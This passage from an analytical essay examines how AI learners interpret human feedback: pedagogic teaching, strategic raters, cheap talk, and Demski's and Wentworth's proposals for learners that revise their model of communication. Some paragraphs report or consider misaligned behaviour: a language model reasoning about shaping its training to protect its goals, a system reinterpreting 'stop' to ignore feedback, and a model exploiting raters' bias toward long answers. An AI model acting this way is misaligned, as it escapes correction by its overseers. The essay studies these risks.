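This holds even when people teach imperfectly, as long as their efforts leave a literal learner no worse off than if they hadn't tried. It also requires the learner to respond perfectly to the teacher it assumes.

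Milli and Dragan illustrate the result with a robot that knows it may use the pavement and watches a person walk to find out whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that the grass is off limits and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it becomes 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 67% sure. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain.

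To see what this costs, suppose the robot later reaches a short cut across the grass. Taking it earns 4 points if the grass is fine and loses 6 if it isn't. Going round earns nothing, and asking first costs 1 point. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal learner asks, since a one in three chance of 4 points is worth more than 1 point. A pedagogic learner sees no need to ask and goes round. If the grass is fine half the time, they earn on average:

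| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic teacher | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Literal teacher | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The literal learner has the better worst case, 1.25 points against 1.00, and the theorem guarantees that its worst case is never lower than the pedagogic learner's. But a designer may also care about the average. Here, reading a teacher literally loses 0.50 points compared with the right assumption, while reading a literal person as a teacher loses only 0.25, so the pedagogic learner earns more on average when more than a third of people teach. The theorem is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't settle which learner to build.

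### Real people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then compared the two learners on the coloured-tile routes from *Showing versus Doing*, where each learner had to guess which of the eight sets of rules applied. In their model, a pedagogic teacher earns the usual points plus a bonus whenever a step makes a literal learner more confident in the right rules. They kept the model settings that had best matched people's routes in earlier work.

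As the theorem predicts, the literal learner was more accurate with people who were teaching than the pedagogic learner was with people who weren't. With people who were teaching, the pedagogic learner was slightly less accurate than the literal learner, although the difference was not statistically significant. This was surprising because the pedagogic learner should have been much more accurate with them. The literal learner was therefore at least as accurate with both groups. The pedagogic learner did better in simulations where the teachers followed the model exactly, so the problem was that people didn't teach exactly as the model assumes.

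Some of those people may not have been teaching. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group, while the literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a teaching group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal learner's accuracy hardly changed.

They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from step to step. An even mix best fitted the group as a whole. If everyone had mixed the styles evenly, the pedagogic learner would still have been 97% accurate, but its accuracy again fell to 90% when they estimated a separate mix for each person.

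Even at 90%, the pedagogic learner would have beaten the literal one, so literal behaviour among the teachers explains only part of the gap. People must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways. The result comes from one task and one model of teaching, and a better model might reverse it. But this was a respectable model that researchers had already fitted to this kind of data, and most developers will not have one like it.

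### Better predictions and worse conclusions

Giving the pedagogic learner the mixed model didn't make its conclusions any more accurate, even though that model predicted people's routes far better than either pure model. Milli and Dragan prove that a human model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals.

The proof uses two small tables, which we can read as models of a cook who wants soup or salad. In nine observations, three cooks wanted soup. Two of them took out a pot and one chopped tomatoes. Six wanted salad, of whom two chopped tomatoes and four washed spinach. The models give each action these probabilities:

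| | Takes out a pot | Chops tomatoes | Washes spinach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, soup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, salad | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, soup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, salad | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts the actions better. It gives the nine observations a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times the (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ that model 2 gives them.

Now suppose a learner has to infer the dish from the action, and starts by thinking soup and salad equally likely. Under either model a pot means soup and spinach means salad, so only the tomatoes matter. With model 1 they leave the learner at 50%. With model 2 they make salad 67% likely. Of the three cooks who chopped tomatoes, one wanted soup and two wanted salad, so the probability that each learner gives to the true dishes is

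- model 1: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 12.5%
- model 2: 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or 14.8%

(The paper prints one exponent too high for model 2, which would reverse the comparison, but its claim is correct.)

The example is less alarming than it sounds, because the fault is in the learner's prior and not in model 1, which matches the observed frequencies exactly. Twice as many cooks wanted salad as soup, which the prior doesn't reflect. Model 2 does better because it happens to make an error that cancels out the error in the prior. With the right prior, model 1 would also reach 4/27. Still, a developer has neither an exact model nor an exact prior. A model can also improve its predictions by capturing habits unrelated to the person's goal, such as washing one's hands before cooking. Developers should therefore test a human model on cases where they know what the person wanted, as well as on how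 well it predicts behavior.

### Working out who is teaching

People quickly adapt their interpretations to a particular speaker over the course of an interaction, as Mayn found in two kinds of experiment.

A machine could do this with Bayes' rule, provided it sometimes learns the right answer afterwards. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its owner is teaching, sees her take the pavement, and later finds out that the grass was fine. If a literal person would take the pavement half the time, and a pedagogic person only 5% of the time, by mistake, the probability that she was teaching drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 9%. But knowing how often someone teaches doesn't help much if the learner misunderstands how they teach, which may be why the mixed model failed.

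Milli and Dragan would rather make robots easier to teach. A simple robot may be better than a clever one if people can predict what the simple one will conclude. In the grass example, a person who starts teaching a literal learner raises the average from 1.25 to 1.50, and a person who forgets to teach leaves it at 1.25.

### Guiding people towards the assumed model

Developers can also keep their model of the human and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short paths.

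People can compare paths by the number of points the vehicle collects or by regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, winning the lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. A learner that assumes the wrong standard will misread a sincere answer.

They tried showing people each path's score on the chosen standard, teaching people to calculate that score, and rewording the question. The last column of the table shows whether each method made a program that assumed the same standard more likely to learn rewards that led to near-optimal play.

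| Intervention | Standard | People (with / without it) | Did answers move towards the standard? | Were the learned rewards better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the standard | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach the standard | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in a different game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
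| Teach it in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Points | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the score is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate it would already know what people want. Teaching is more practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that having to learn regret and then a new game tired people out. There was also less to gain from training, because people's answers without training in that experiment already fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted points.

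Rewording the question is the easiest option. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small and hard to control. In a version of the game where tunnels lead to random places, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle would end up. The only significant shift was towards regret, which a different question was supposed to encourage.

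Most of these groups were tiny, and everyone already knew what the vehicle was supposed to achieve. The study therefore shows that people can learn to express a known goal in a particular way, whereas raters who judge a chatbot's answers also have to work out the goal.

### Teachers with something else in mind

People who know they are training a machine may stop reporting what they themselves would choose. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five studies with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Participants who were training an AI changed their behaviour to instil the routines they wanted it to have.

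In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers asked whether people do this for gain. Some participants knew the AI would later respond to their own proposals. They could have profited by accepting unfair offers and so teaching the AI to accept theirs, but they refused them. Treiman and colleagues attribute the refusals to intuition rather than calculation.

A learner with a communication prior would be right to treat these people's feedback as a message. But the message was about how the AI should behave. If the learner took it as a report of the person's own taste for money, it would draw the wrong conclusion, however well it understood teaching.

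Other raters have no message to send. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers often express no real preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers. Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A over answer B. It could be that 60% prefer A, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% are guessing, with half of the guesses going to A. A learner that looks for a reason behind every choice will infer reasons for the guesses too. Asking the same people again would help separate the two cases, because guessers will often change their answers.

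A sincere teacher can also be deceived by someone else. Suppose a company plants false reviews of its product, and a rater who has read them prefers answers that recommend it. Even if the rater communicated perfectly, the learner would only pick up the rater's false belief. The learner should treat the rating as evidence of what the rater believes, infer that the rater wants reliable products, and check the reviews itself.

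### When teacher and learner want different things

All of these teachers want the learner to get things right. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what happens when a teacher only partly wants this. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" when sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and nobody can check them.

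Suppose a rater knows how long a chatbot's answers should be to suit its readers, on a scale from 0 (a line) to 1 (ten pages). The learner wants to match that length and starts out thinking all lengths are equally likely. The rater wants the answers to be longer than that by an amount b, say 0.1. If the rater gave exact figures and the learner believed them, the rater would add 0.1 to each. A learner that expected this would subtract 0.1, the rater would then add 0.2, and so on. A code with exact figures therefore can't be a fixed point.

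A cruder code can. Let "short" mean any length below a, and "long" any length above it. The learner responds with the middle of each range, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. A rater who knows that the right length is exactly a wants a + b, and must find the two responses equally good, so a + b has to lie halfway between them:

a + b = (2a + 1)/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b

With b at 0.1, the dividing line is 0.3, and the learner picks 0.15 for "short" and 0.65 for "long". The rater no longer gains by exaggerating, because the only possible exaggeration is a big one. A rater who knows that the right length is 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65.

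With more messages, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, so only a limited number fit. The table shows the most detailed code possible and how much it reduces the learner's average squared error.

| Difference in interests, b | Distinct messages | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

Once b reaches a quarter of the scale, the learner does best to ignore the rater. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the original proof that codes of this form exist. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, every cruder code is also stable, including the crudest, in which the learner ignores everything.

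A better model of the human wouldn't solve this problem. The learner in the example already knows exactly what the rater wants and by how much it differs, and it still can't recover the right length. More rounds of reasoning about each other made the clues more informative in the clue game, but here they destroy information that a naive pair would have shared.

Zack M. Davis's *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs* explains how a receiver can trust a sender whose interests conflict with its own. Every gazelle would like to tell a cheetah that it is too fast to catch, so a cheetah has no reason to listen. But a weak gazelle can't leap high into the air with stiff legs, so the cheetah can believe one that does. Such signals are wasteful and can express very little. Davis adds that honest messages can take little effort as long as dishonest ones harm the sender,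 for instance by damaging a liar's reputation. This suggests that a machine learner should check a sample of what its teachers tell it and make sure they know that it does.

### Messages meant to persuade

A learner can still reason about why a biased teacher chose a message. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) takes a kind of recursive model that linguists use and extends it to speakers who want to persuade. The extended model explains why a weak argument for something can make people think less of it.

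Suppose a car on sale has a 50% chance of being good, and the seller mentions only that it has a good stereo. If 60% of good cars and 50% of bad ones have a good stereo, a literal learner raises the chance that the car is good to 55%. But a seller would mention the strongest point available. If 80% of good cars and 10% of bad ones have a stronger selling point than the stereo, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 21%. The model predicts this reversal only when the listener expects the speaker to be persuading and to prefer strong arguments.

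Omissions are more dangerous. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues discuss people who mislead without lying, such as an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. A learner that assumes its teacher is helpful is especially vulnerable to this, because it treats what the teacher leaves out as evidence.

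Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of causing side effects, and the investigator doesn't mention any. If a helpful investigator would mention existing side effects 90% of the time, the chance that the drug has them falls to 9%, just as the taught children concluded that the toy did nothing else. If the company's investigator would never mention them, the chance stays at 50%. A learner that thinks each kind of investigator is equally likely should put the chance at 35%. So the learner can keep its communication prior, as long as that prior includes the possibility that the teacher wants it to be wrong.

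Psychologists call this kind of watchfulness "epistemic vigilance", and people already have some of it. *Under the Influence* (2026), which studies whether language models have it too, cites evidence that people find research less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

### Raters with a stake in the result

When many people train one model, each has a reason to exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic as soon as they understand how the developer combines their answers. Fitting a single reward to everyone's comparisons can amount to a Borda count, a voting method in which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

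Suppose three raters rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer A pretend B is worst by ranking the answers A, C, B, then B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7. They don't believe that C is better than B, but a learner that takes their ballots literally will infer that they do.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and gets the result he wants by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody.

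Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method will, in the worst case, give people at most 1/k of the average benefit they could have had. The proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. A method that always follows one rater does very badly if the others want the opposite, however much data it has.

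They avoid this problem by assuming that the system can vary each feature of its behaviour independently. The learner can then estimate what each rater wants and take the median. If three raters want lengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.53, and the third rater can raise it to 0.9 by claiming to want 2.0. The median stays at 0.5 however much the third rater exaggerates. Their full method also allows for errors in the estimates by preparing for the worst plausible case. It is only approximately strategyproof, but raters have less to gain from misreporting as each makes more comparisons, as long as those comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. The result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

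*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers a simpler rule of picking a rater at random and doing what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, since a rater's answers matter only if that rater is picked. The paper finds that preference training with anonymous raters turns into this rule in a limiting case. The rule is fair in that everyone has a chance of being picked, but most people may dislike the outcome.

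Payment is another option, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that most payment schemes cover a single round of feedback, while workers who give feedback repeatedly have more opportunity to seek long-term influence. In earlier work, Hao and Duan adjust each rater's weight over time to favour the most accurate rater, so that a rater who lies loses influence.

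*Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with ordinary, unvetted users. It uses differences in quality between models to filter and weight users' comparisons. This should work well against careless users, but less well against someone who answers honestly on most topics and lies about one.

These methods all limit how much any one rater can influence the result, without interpreting what the rater meant by an answer. They therefore still work when the learner has misjudged the rater's motives, which makes them a sensible safeguard for a learner with a communication prior. Such a learner could interpret each person's feedback as a message and then combine the results with something like a median.

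The learner may also have goals of its own. Højmark and Newman (2026), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that this language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models. It apparently does this to protect goals that it believes its developers share. A model with other goals could use the same understanding of its trainers to keep them from correcting it, so modelling the trainer does not by itself make a learner cooperative.

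## Can the learner revise its own model of communication?

A model of the person that doesn't fit would matter less if the learner could notice the mismatch and change the model. Demski doubted that it could when Wentworth first described the communication prior in a comment on *Learning Normativity*. Demski agreed that a system has to understand feedback as an attempt to communicate, and admitted that the agenda lacked this. But designers who start from that idea have to build in one particular model of communication, and Demski objected that "the system can never get beyond this".

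The objection rests on a general feature of Bayesian learning. Evidence only shifts probability among the possibilities the learner started with, so a possibility the designers left out stays at zero. If the human model covers only raters who make random slips, the learner will never conclude that its raters share a bias, however much feedback it gets.

### Feedback that can be read again

Demski wanted the system to be able to reinterpret feedback. It would learn a rule for inferring what people meant from what they said, and would apply an improved rule to old feedback as well as new. This goes further than allowing for errors. As Jérémy puts it in his review, the system should be able to learn to distrust entire types of feedback.

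Suppose a learner assigns a 50% probability to users wanting long answers and a 90% probability to its raters being sincere. If the raters are sincere, they choose the answer that suits users 80% of the time. If not, they are swayed by length and choose the long answer 80% of the time, whatever users want. Three ratings in a row favour the long answer. A developer then warns that the raters seem to be swayed by length, and this warning is ten times as likely if they are swayed by length as it is if they are sincere.

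| Possibility | At the start | After three ratings | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users want long answers, raters are sincere | 45% | 81% | 31% |
| Users don't, raters are sincere | 45% | 1% | less than 1% |
| Users want long answers, raters are swayed | 5% | 9% | 34% |
| Users don't, raters are swayed | 5% | 9% | 34% |

The ratings make the learner 90% sure that users want long answers. The warning lowers this to 65% without any new ratings, because it makes the earlier ratings weaker evidence. A learner whose model allowed only sincere raters would be 98% sure after the ratings, and the warning would not change that.

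But someone had to decide how far the learner should believe the warning. The learner could learn that too, from feedback on earlier warnings, but it would then need a rule for interpreting that feedback. Demski describes the same sequence for values. Designers can specify them, have the system learn them, or have it learn how to learn them. Each step helps but leaves a new rule to specify. Jérémy concludes that learning the rule that takes the system from what was said to what was meant only restates the problem, since the system can't fully trust feedback at any level.

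A learner may also be wrong about what a rating is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgments, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of the population. Suppose 30% of raters object to a joke. If they are standing in for the designers, they may have misapplied the designers' policy. If they are providing evidence about whether the joke offends people, their answers show that it offends quite a few. If they have authority, the outcome depends on how the developer counts votes. Coyne finds that developers rarely say which role raters have, so a learner built to assume one role could misread raters who had another in mind.

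### The program as a message

Wentworth's way out was to have the learner treat its own source code as one more message from the programmer. Here is how it might recognise a bug. Suppose raters begin with 100 practice ratings, which the programmer wants the learner to skip. By mistake, the programmer writes a line that skips everything after the first 100. An ordinary program would go on to learn from the practice ratings alone. A learner that treats the line as a message could reason as follows:

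1. The programmer wanted either to skip the practice ratings or to use nothing else.
2. Hardly anyone would want to use only practice ratings, so this has a probability of perhaps 1 in 1,000.
3. A programmer who did want this would type the line 99% of the time. One who wanted the opposite would type it 1% of the time, because the two commands look so similar.
4. The probability of a slip is therefore 0.999 × 0.01 / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99), or 91%.

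The learner could then ask the programmer, or correct the line and use the other ratings. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* points out that it can do this only if it can inspect and change its own program. The slip must also leave this reasoning intact. If the slip were in the part that compares explanations, and made the learner choose the less likely one, the learner would conclude that the line was correct.

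The result also depends on the human model. If the designers had told the learner that programmers make such slips only once in 100,000 lines, the probability of a slip would be 1%, and the learner would keep using the practice ratings. Wentworth proposed treating the human model as a message too. The learner could then consider whether the designers had meant to type 100 rather than 100,000. But to judge that, it needs to know roughly how often people mistype numbers, which is also part of the human model. The learner can use one part of the model to correct another only if enough of the model is right to begin with, so the basin of attraction now has to cover the program as well as the meanings of messages.

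Wentworth described a learner that can revise its own model of communication as learning "at the outermost level". Such a learner might discover that its whole picture of people as agents was wrong, or that it should be playing a different game, and still recover. The drawback is that it has nothing fixed to rely on.

Demski granted that this could in principle overcome the objection, but thought it seemed very difficult. Wentworth largely agreed, writing that the strategy relies heavily on the system moving beyond its first model of communication and that "we have essentially no theory to back that up". The results about slightly wrong starting assumptions don't provide that theory. They cover changes to the numbers in the learner's tables or in its model of a person, but not changes to its rule for drawing conclusions, which a bug can cause.

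### One fixed point for every level

Demski preferred to first work out how a system could learn at every level. People could then teach it about communication as part of a broader education, which would also cover why it shouldn't manipulate them. Demski's first attempt at such a system was a design called recursive quantilizers.

A quantilizer is a program designed to allow for errors in its own scores. It scores options from a mostly safe source and picks one at random from a chosen fraction with the best scores. If one option in 10,000 from the source is disastrous, picking from the best 1% raises the chance of disaster to at most one in 100.

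Demski's system also has to learn the scoring method, the source and the fraction, so each candidate contains all three along with an answer to the actual task. The system draws three candidates, takes the scoring method from the first, the source from the second and the fraction from the third, and uses them to pick a new candidate. It repeats this until the candidates' probabilities stop changing. At that fixed point, a single set of probabilities covers every level, from answers to methods of judging methods. As with Wentworth's formula, there are many fixed points, some of them terrible, and the starting probabilities determine which one the system reaches. People steer the system by giving feedback that changes those starting probabilities.

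Demski himself says the most serious flaw is that this feedback can't be reinterpreted. Someone has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the probabilities, and the translation stays fixed. Suppose a user writes "very funny" under a joke, and the translation makes candidates that would tell the joke more likely. Even if the system later learns that this user is usually sarcastic, the next "very funny" will still shift the probabilities in the same direction, because what the system learns about people doesn't affect how it learns from them.

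### Listening and reinterpreting

Demski soon revised the design so that later stages could reread the whole record of feedback. The first stage takes the feedback literally, and later stages are supposed to interpret it with more understanding. Demski wanted a system that could reinterpret any feedback but would never stop responding to it. These aims conflict, because a system free to reinterpret "stop" can decide that the person didn't mean it. The literal first stage is meant to prevent this by letting people rule out candidates that ignore feedback, as well as candidates that would tolerate others ignoring it.

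In theory, the system has all the feedback before it starts, but in practice people would add feedback as they saw what the system did. Demski conceded that a half-developed system could easily start ignoring feedback on important matters where it was sure that people were mistaken. Shah also worried that the first few pieces of feedback would determine how the system interpreted everything after them. Demski replied that developers could restart the training whenever new feedback arrived, so that the order wouldn't matter, but described this as an ideal to approximate because it would take too much computation. Shah did not see how restarting would remove the problem, and the discussion ended there.

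Demski also came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point, because the risk can grow with every round. In the example above, a second round could raise the limit on the chance of disaster from 1% to 100%.

A later post in Demski's sequence *Pointing at Normativity* argues that people should be able to give feedback on everything in the system, including its beliefs and methods. If they can give only rewards, they can never rule out the hypothesis that whatever earns a reward is good, since every reward fits it. People would also have to teach the system to distrust feedback it got by manipulating them. Demski considers such complete feedback necessary but not sufficient. An open question is how to stop the system from changing itself to ignore feedback it has wrongly judged corrupt.

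The most recent post drops the sharp division between evidence and prediction, using the analogy of a betting market in which the price of a claim is its probability. Standard Bayesian evidence is like a judge with unlimited money who fixes the price at 1 for good. Fallible feedback is more like a trader with limited funds. A rater's verdict would move the price partway, and if the price later moved against that verdict, the rater would lose money and have less influence the next time. Trading would thus continually update how much each rater is trusted, without a separate level for doing so.

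One reader objected that the final conclusions of such a process rest only on the intuitions it starts with, so people with different intuitions could reach different conclusions. Jérémy had already warned that self-examining systems might differ in their conclusions about feedback and norms. Both objections seem right. The learners who started on either side of 50% about "a pinch" became certain of opposite codes, and the same could happen to learners who start with different ideas about whom to trust.

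### Stopping early, or settling for good enough

Steiner suggested stopping after a few layers of mutual modelling. The learner still couldn't revise its model, but a crude model might do less harm because each layer can leave out many details of the one below. By the fourth layer, it may not matter that the first only roughly imitated a person.

Steiner was less hopeful about values, because each layer of preferences about preferences seems to need a larger mind that contains the previous one. Real people are also inconsistent and can't keep a complete model of themselves in mind. Steiner worried that anything able to make such a complicated judgment would no longer be much like a human.

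Shah thought an approximate interpretation of feedback might be enough, provided it was uncertain. He suspected that the noisy-choice rule works well simply because it never treats a choice as conclusive. He also doubted that people could give useful feedback at very high levels of abstraction, where they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case.

Shah also separated the training method from the system it produces. A language model trained with a simple and incorrect rule for interpreting comparisons may still learn to take instructions the way people mean them. This is a good reply to the hard-coding objection, because a crude rule in the training program doesn't have to limit what the model understands. But the rule still determines which behaviour the training rewards. A model could understand that its raters are swayed by length and keep writing long answers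 because they score better.

Demski objected that the noisy-choice rule must eventually treat the most common choice as the one people value most, which is wrong when mistakes are more common than correct answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people say the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. The rule would imply that they value the wrong answer more.

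Shah agreed and said developers should update the rule as their systems become more capable. He expected any fixed interpretation to fail eventually, but thought one could keep working until systems were well beyond human ability, when people could use them to help design the next ones. Demski wasn't confident that developers could tell how capable a system was, since a system that imitates people may be cleverer than it appears. Shah's plan leaves the revising to the developers, which is easier than building a learner that revises itself, but it works only if they notice in time that the rule is failing.

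### What behaviour can't reveal

It might seem that a learner could improve its human model simply by watching people for long enough. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this isn't enough. They separated what a person wants from the person's way of turning wants into actions, which includes any biases. With a suitable assumption about the second, any behaviour is compatible with any wants. Take someone who orders cake at every meal:

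| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake | Always picks the best option |
| To avoid cake | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Orders cake by reflex |
| To eat less sugar | Gives in to temptation |

All four explanations predict the same orders, so watching more meals won't show which is right. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the first three are hardly more complicated than a description of the behaviour itself. The fourth sounds most like a real person, but it needs an account of both the goal and the weakness. The learner therefore needs some assumption about people that it can't get from their behaviour.

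If a person says "I wish I could stop ordering cake", the learner can use the sentence only if it assumes that the person means it. A communication prior provides this kind of assumption. Speaking is behaviour too, so the learner can't confirm the prior just by watching people. A learner that was free to drop the prior could decide that people say such things by reflex, which is a reason not to make everything open to revision.

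### Literal meaning and lies

Shortly after Wentworth's post, Demski criticised the usual Bayesian account of communication, in which the meaning of a message is whatever one can infer from it. Suppose Alice says that she never sees Cedrick any more, and Bob replies that Cedrick is married now. Alice can infer that Cedrick is married and that the marriage keeps him away. Both inferences are part of the meaning on this account, and nothing marks the first as what Bob literally said.

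The account also rules out lying. Some predatory fireflies imitate the mating signals of their prey. If 80% of the signals come from mates and 20% from predators, the signal means "80% mate, 20% predator". That is accurate even when a predator sends it, so by this account the predator isn't lying.

Wentworth's learner starts with literal meanings, which determine the fixed point it reaches. But if it came to treat literal meaning as just another statistical pattern to revise, it could lose that starting point. It could also no longer classify a rater's statement as false, only as weak evidence. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski said the criticism didn't make the proposal any less suitable for alignment, since a system that does what people mean needs the implications of what they say as well as the literal content. But a better theory of meaning might help determine which concepts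 the learner's beliefs should use, a question the guessing game doesn't address because its players already know what a triangle is.

Demski later adopted such a theory in *Teleosemantics!*. It holds that a symbol means whatever someone has optimised it to reflect accurately. If a friend blurts out "Your hair is a mess", they chose the words to fit the hair, so the words mean that the hair is a mess, even if the listener infers an insult. Demski distinguishes this from choosing words to make an audience believe something, which can be manipulative. A communication prior assumes that the speaker chooses words for their effect on the audience's beliefs, although Wentworth's ideal teacher wants the learner to believe the right answer. Demski admits that the theory still has trouble with lies and literal meaning, because a socially skilled speaker chooses words for their implications too.

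*Meaning & Agency* (2023), the next post in the sequence, looks for literal meaning in the community of speakers, who correct each other when they confuse "imply" and "infer", write dictionaries, and discourage lying. A liar who claims to be very wealthy isn't trying to be accurate, so the words get their meaning from everyone else's efforts.

The post also defines when one set of beliefs, P1, "endorses" another, P2, about a claim X:

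P1(X | "P2(X) = p") = p

Suppose Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't. If Alice learned that Bob was 99% sure of heads, she would become 99% sure too, so she endorses his beliefs about the coin. Bob would not adopt her estimate of 50%. Demski considers this asymmetry important, because someone who could endorse only their own opinions could never improve. A learner might use the same test before changing how it interprets feedback, by checking whether, given its current beliefs, it endorses the beliefs it would have under the new interpretation.

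A long series of such changes could still go wrong, because someone who trusts Zoe over Yann and Yann over Xia shouldn't always trust Zoe over Xia. Demski had expected that advisers could be ranked this way by endorsement, but a reader found a counterexample. Suppose Alice wants to predict a coin flip. Yann guesses correctly 75% of the time and Zoe 99% of the time, while Xia reveals only whether Zoe is wrong. Alice should follow Zoe over Yann, and Yann over Xia, because Xia's report alone tells her nothing about the coin. But if she hears both Zoe and Xia, she shouldn't always follow Zoe, because Xia can reveal Zoe's mistakes.

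### Adapting to a partner

People revise their model of communication in a more limited way whenever they get used to how someone talks. Robert Hawkins and colleagues studied this with games in which two people repeatedly describe odd geometric figures to each other. A long description, such as "the one that looks like a skater with one leg out", soon shrinks to "the skater". People go back to longer descriptions with a new partner, but after a label has worked with several partners, they gradually come to expect it to work with strangers too. In Hawkins and colleagues' 2023 model, each person learns about the current partner and the whole community at the same time.

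Suppose an assistant has worked with ten people, nine of whom used "soon" to mean today and one to mean this week. A new colleague asks for two reports "soon" and is content to get both at the end of the week. If someone who meant today would be content with such a delay 10% of the time, and someone who meant this week 80% of the time, the assistant should be 88% sure that this colleague means this week (0.1 × 0.8² / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1²)). The probability that the next stranger means this week rises only from 10% to 17%, because one colleague is weak evidence about everyone else.

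Machines can do this too. In 2020, Hawkins and colleagues started with a general language model and let it keep learning from each partner during the game. The model communicated more accurately and efficiently as the game went on, including with human partners.

If this kind of learner misjudges one colleague, its beliefs about the community are still mostly right, and it can start again from those. But it revises only its beliefs about what words mean to a particular person. It still assumes that its partner is trying to be understood, so it would adapt just as readily to a colleague who was misleading it on purpose.
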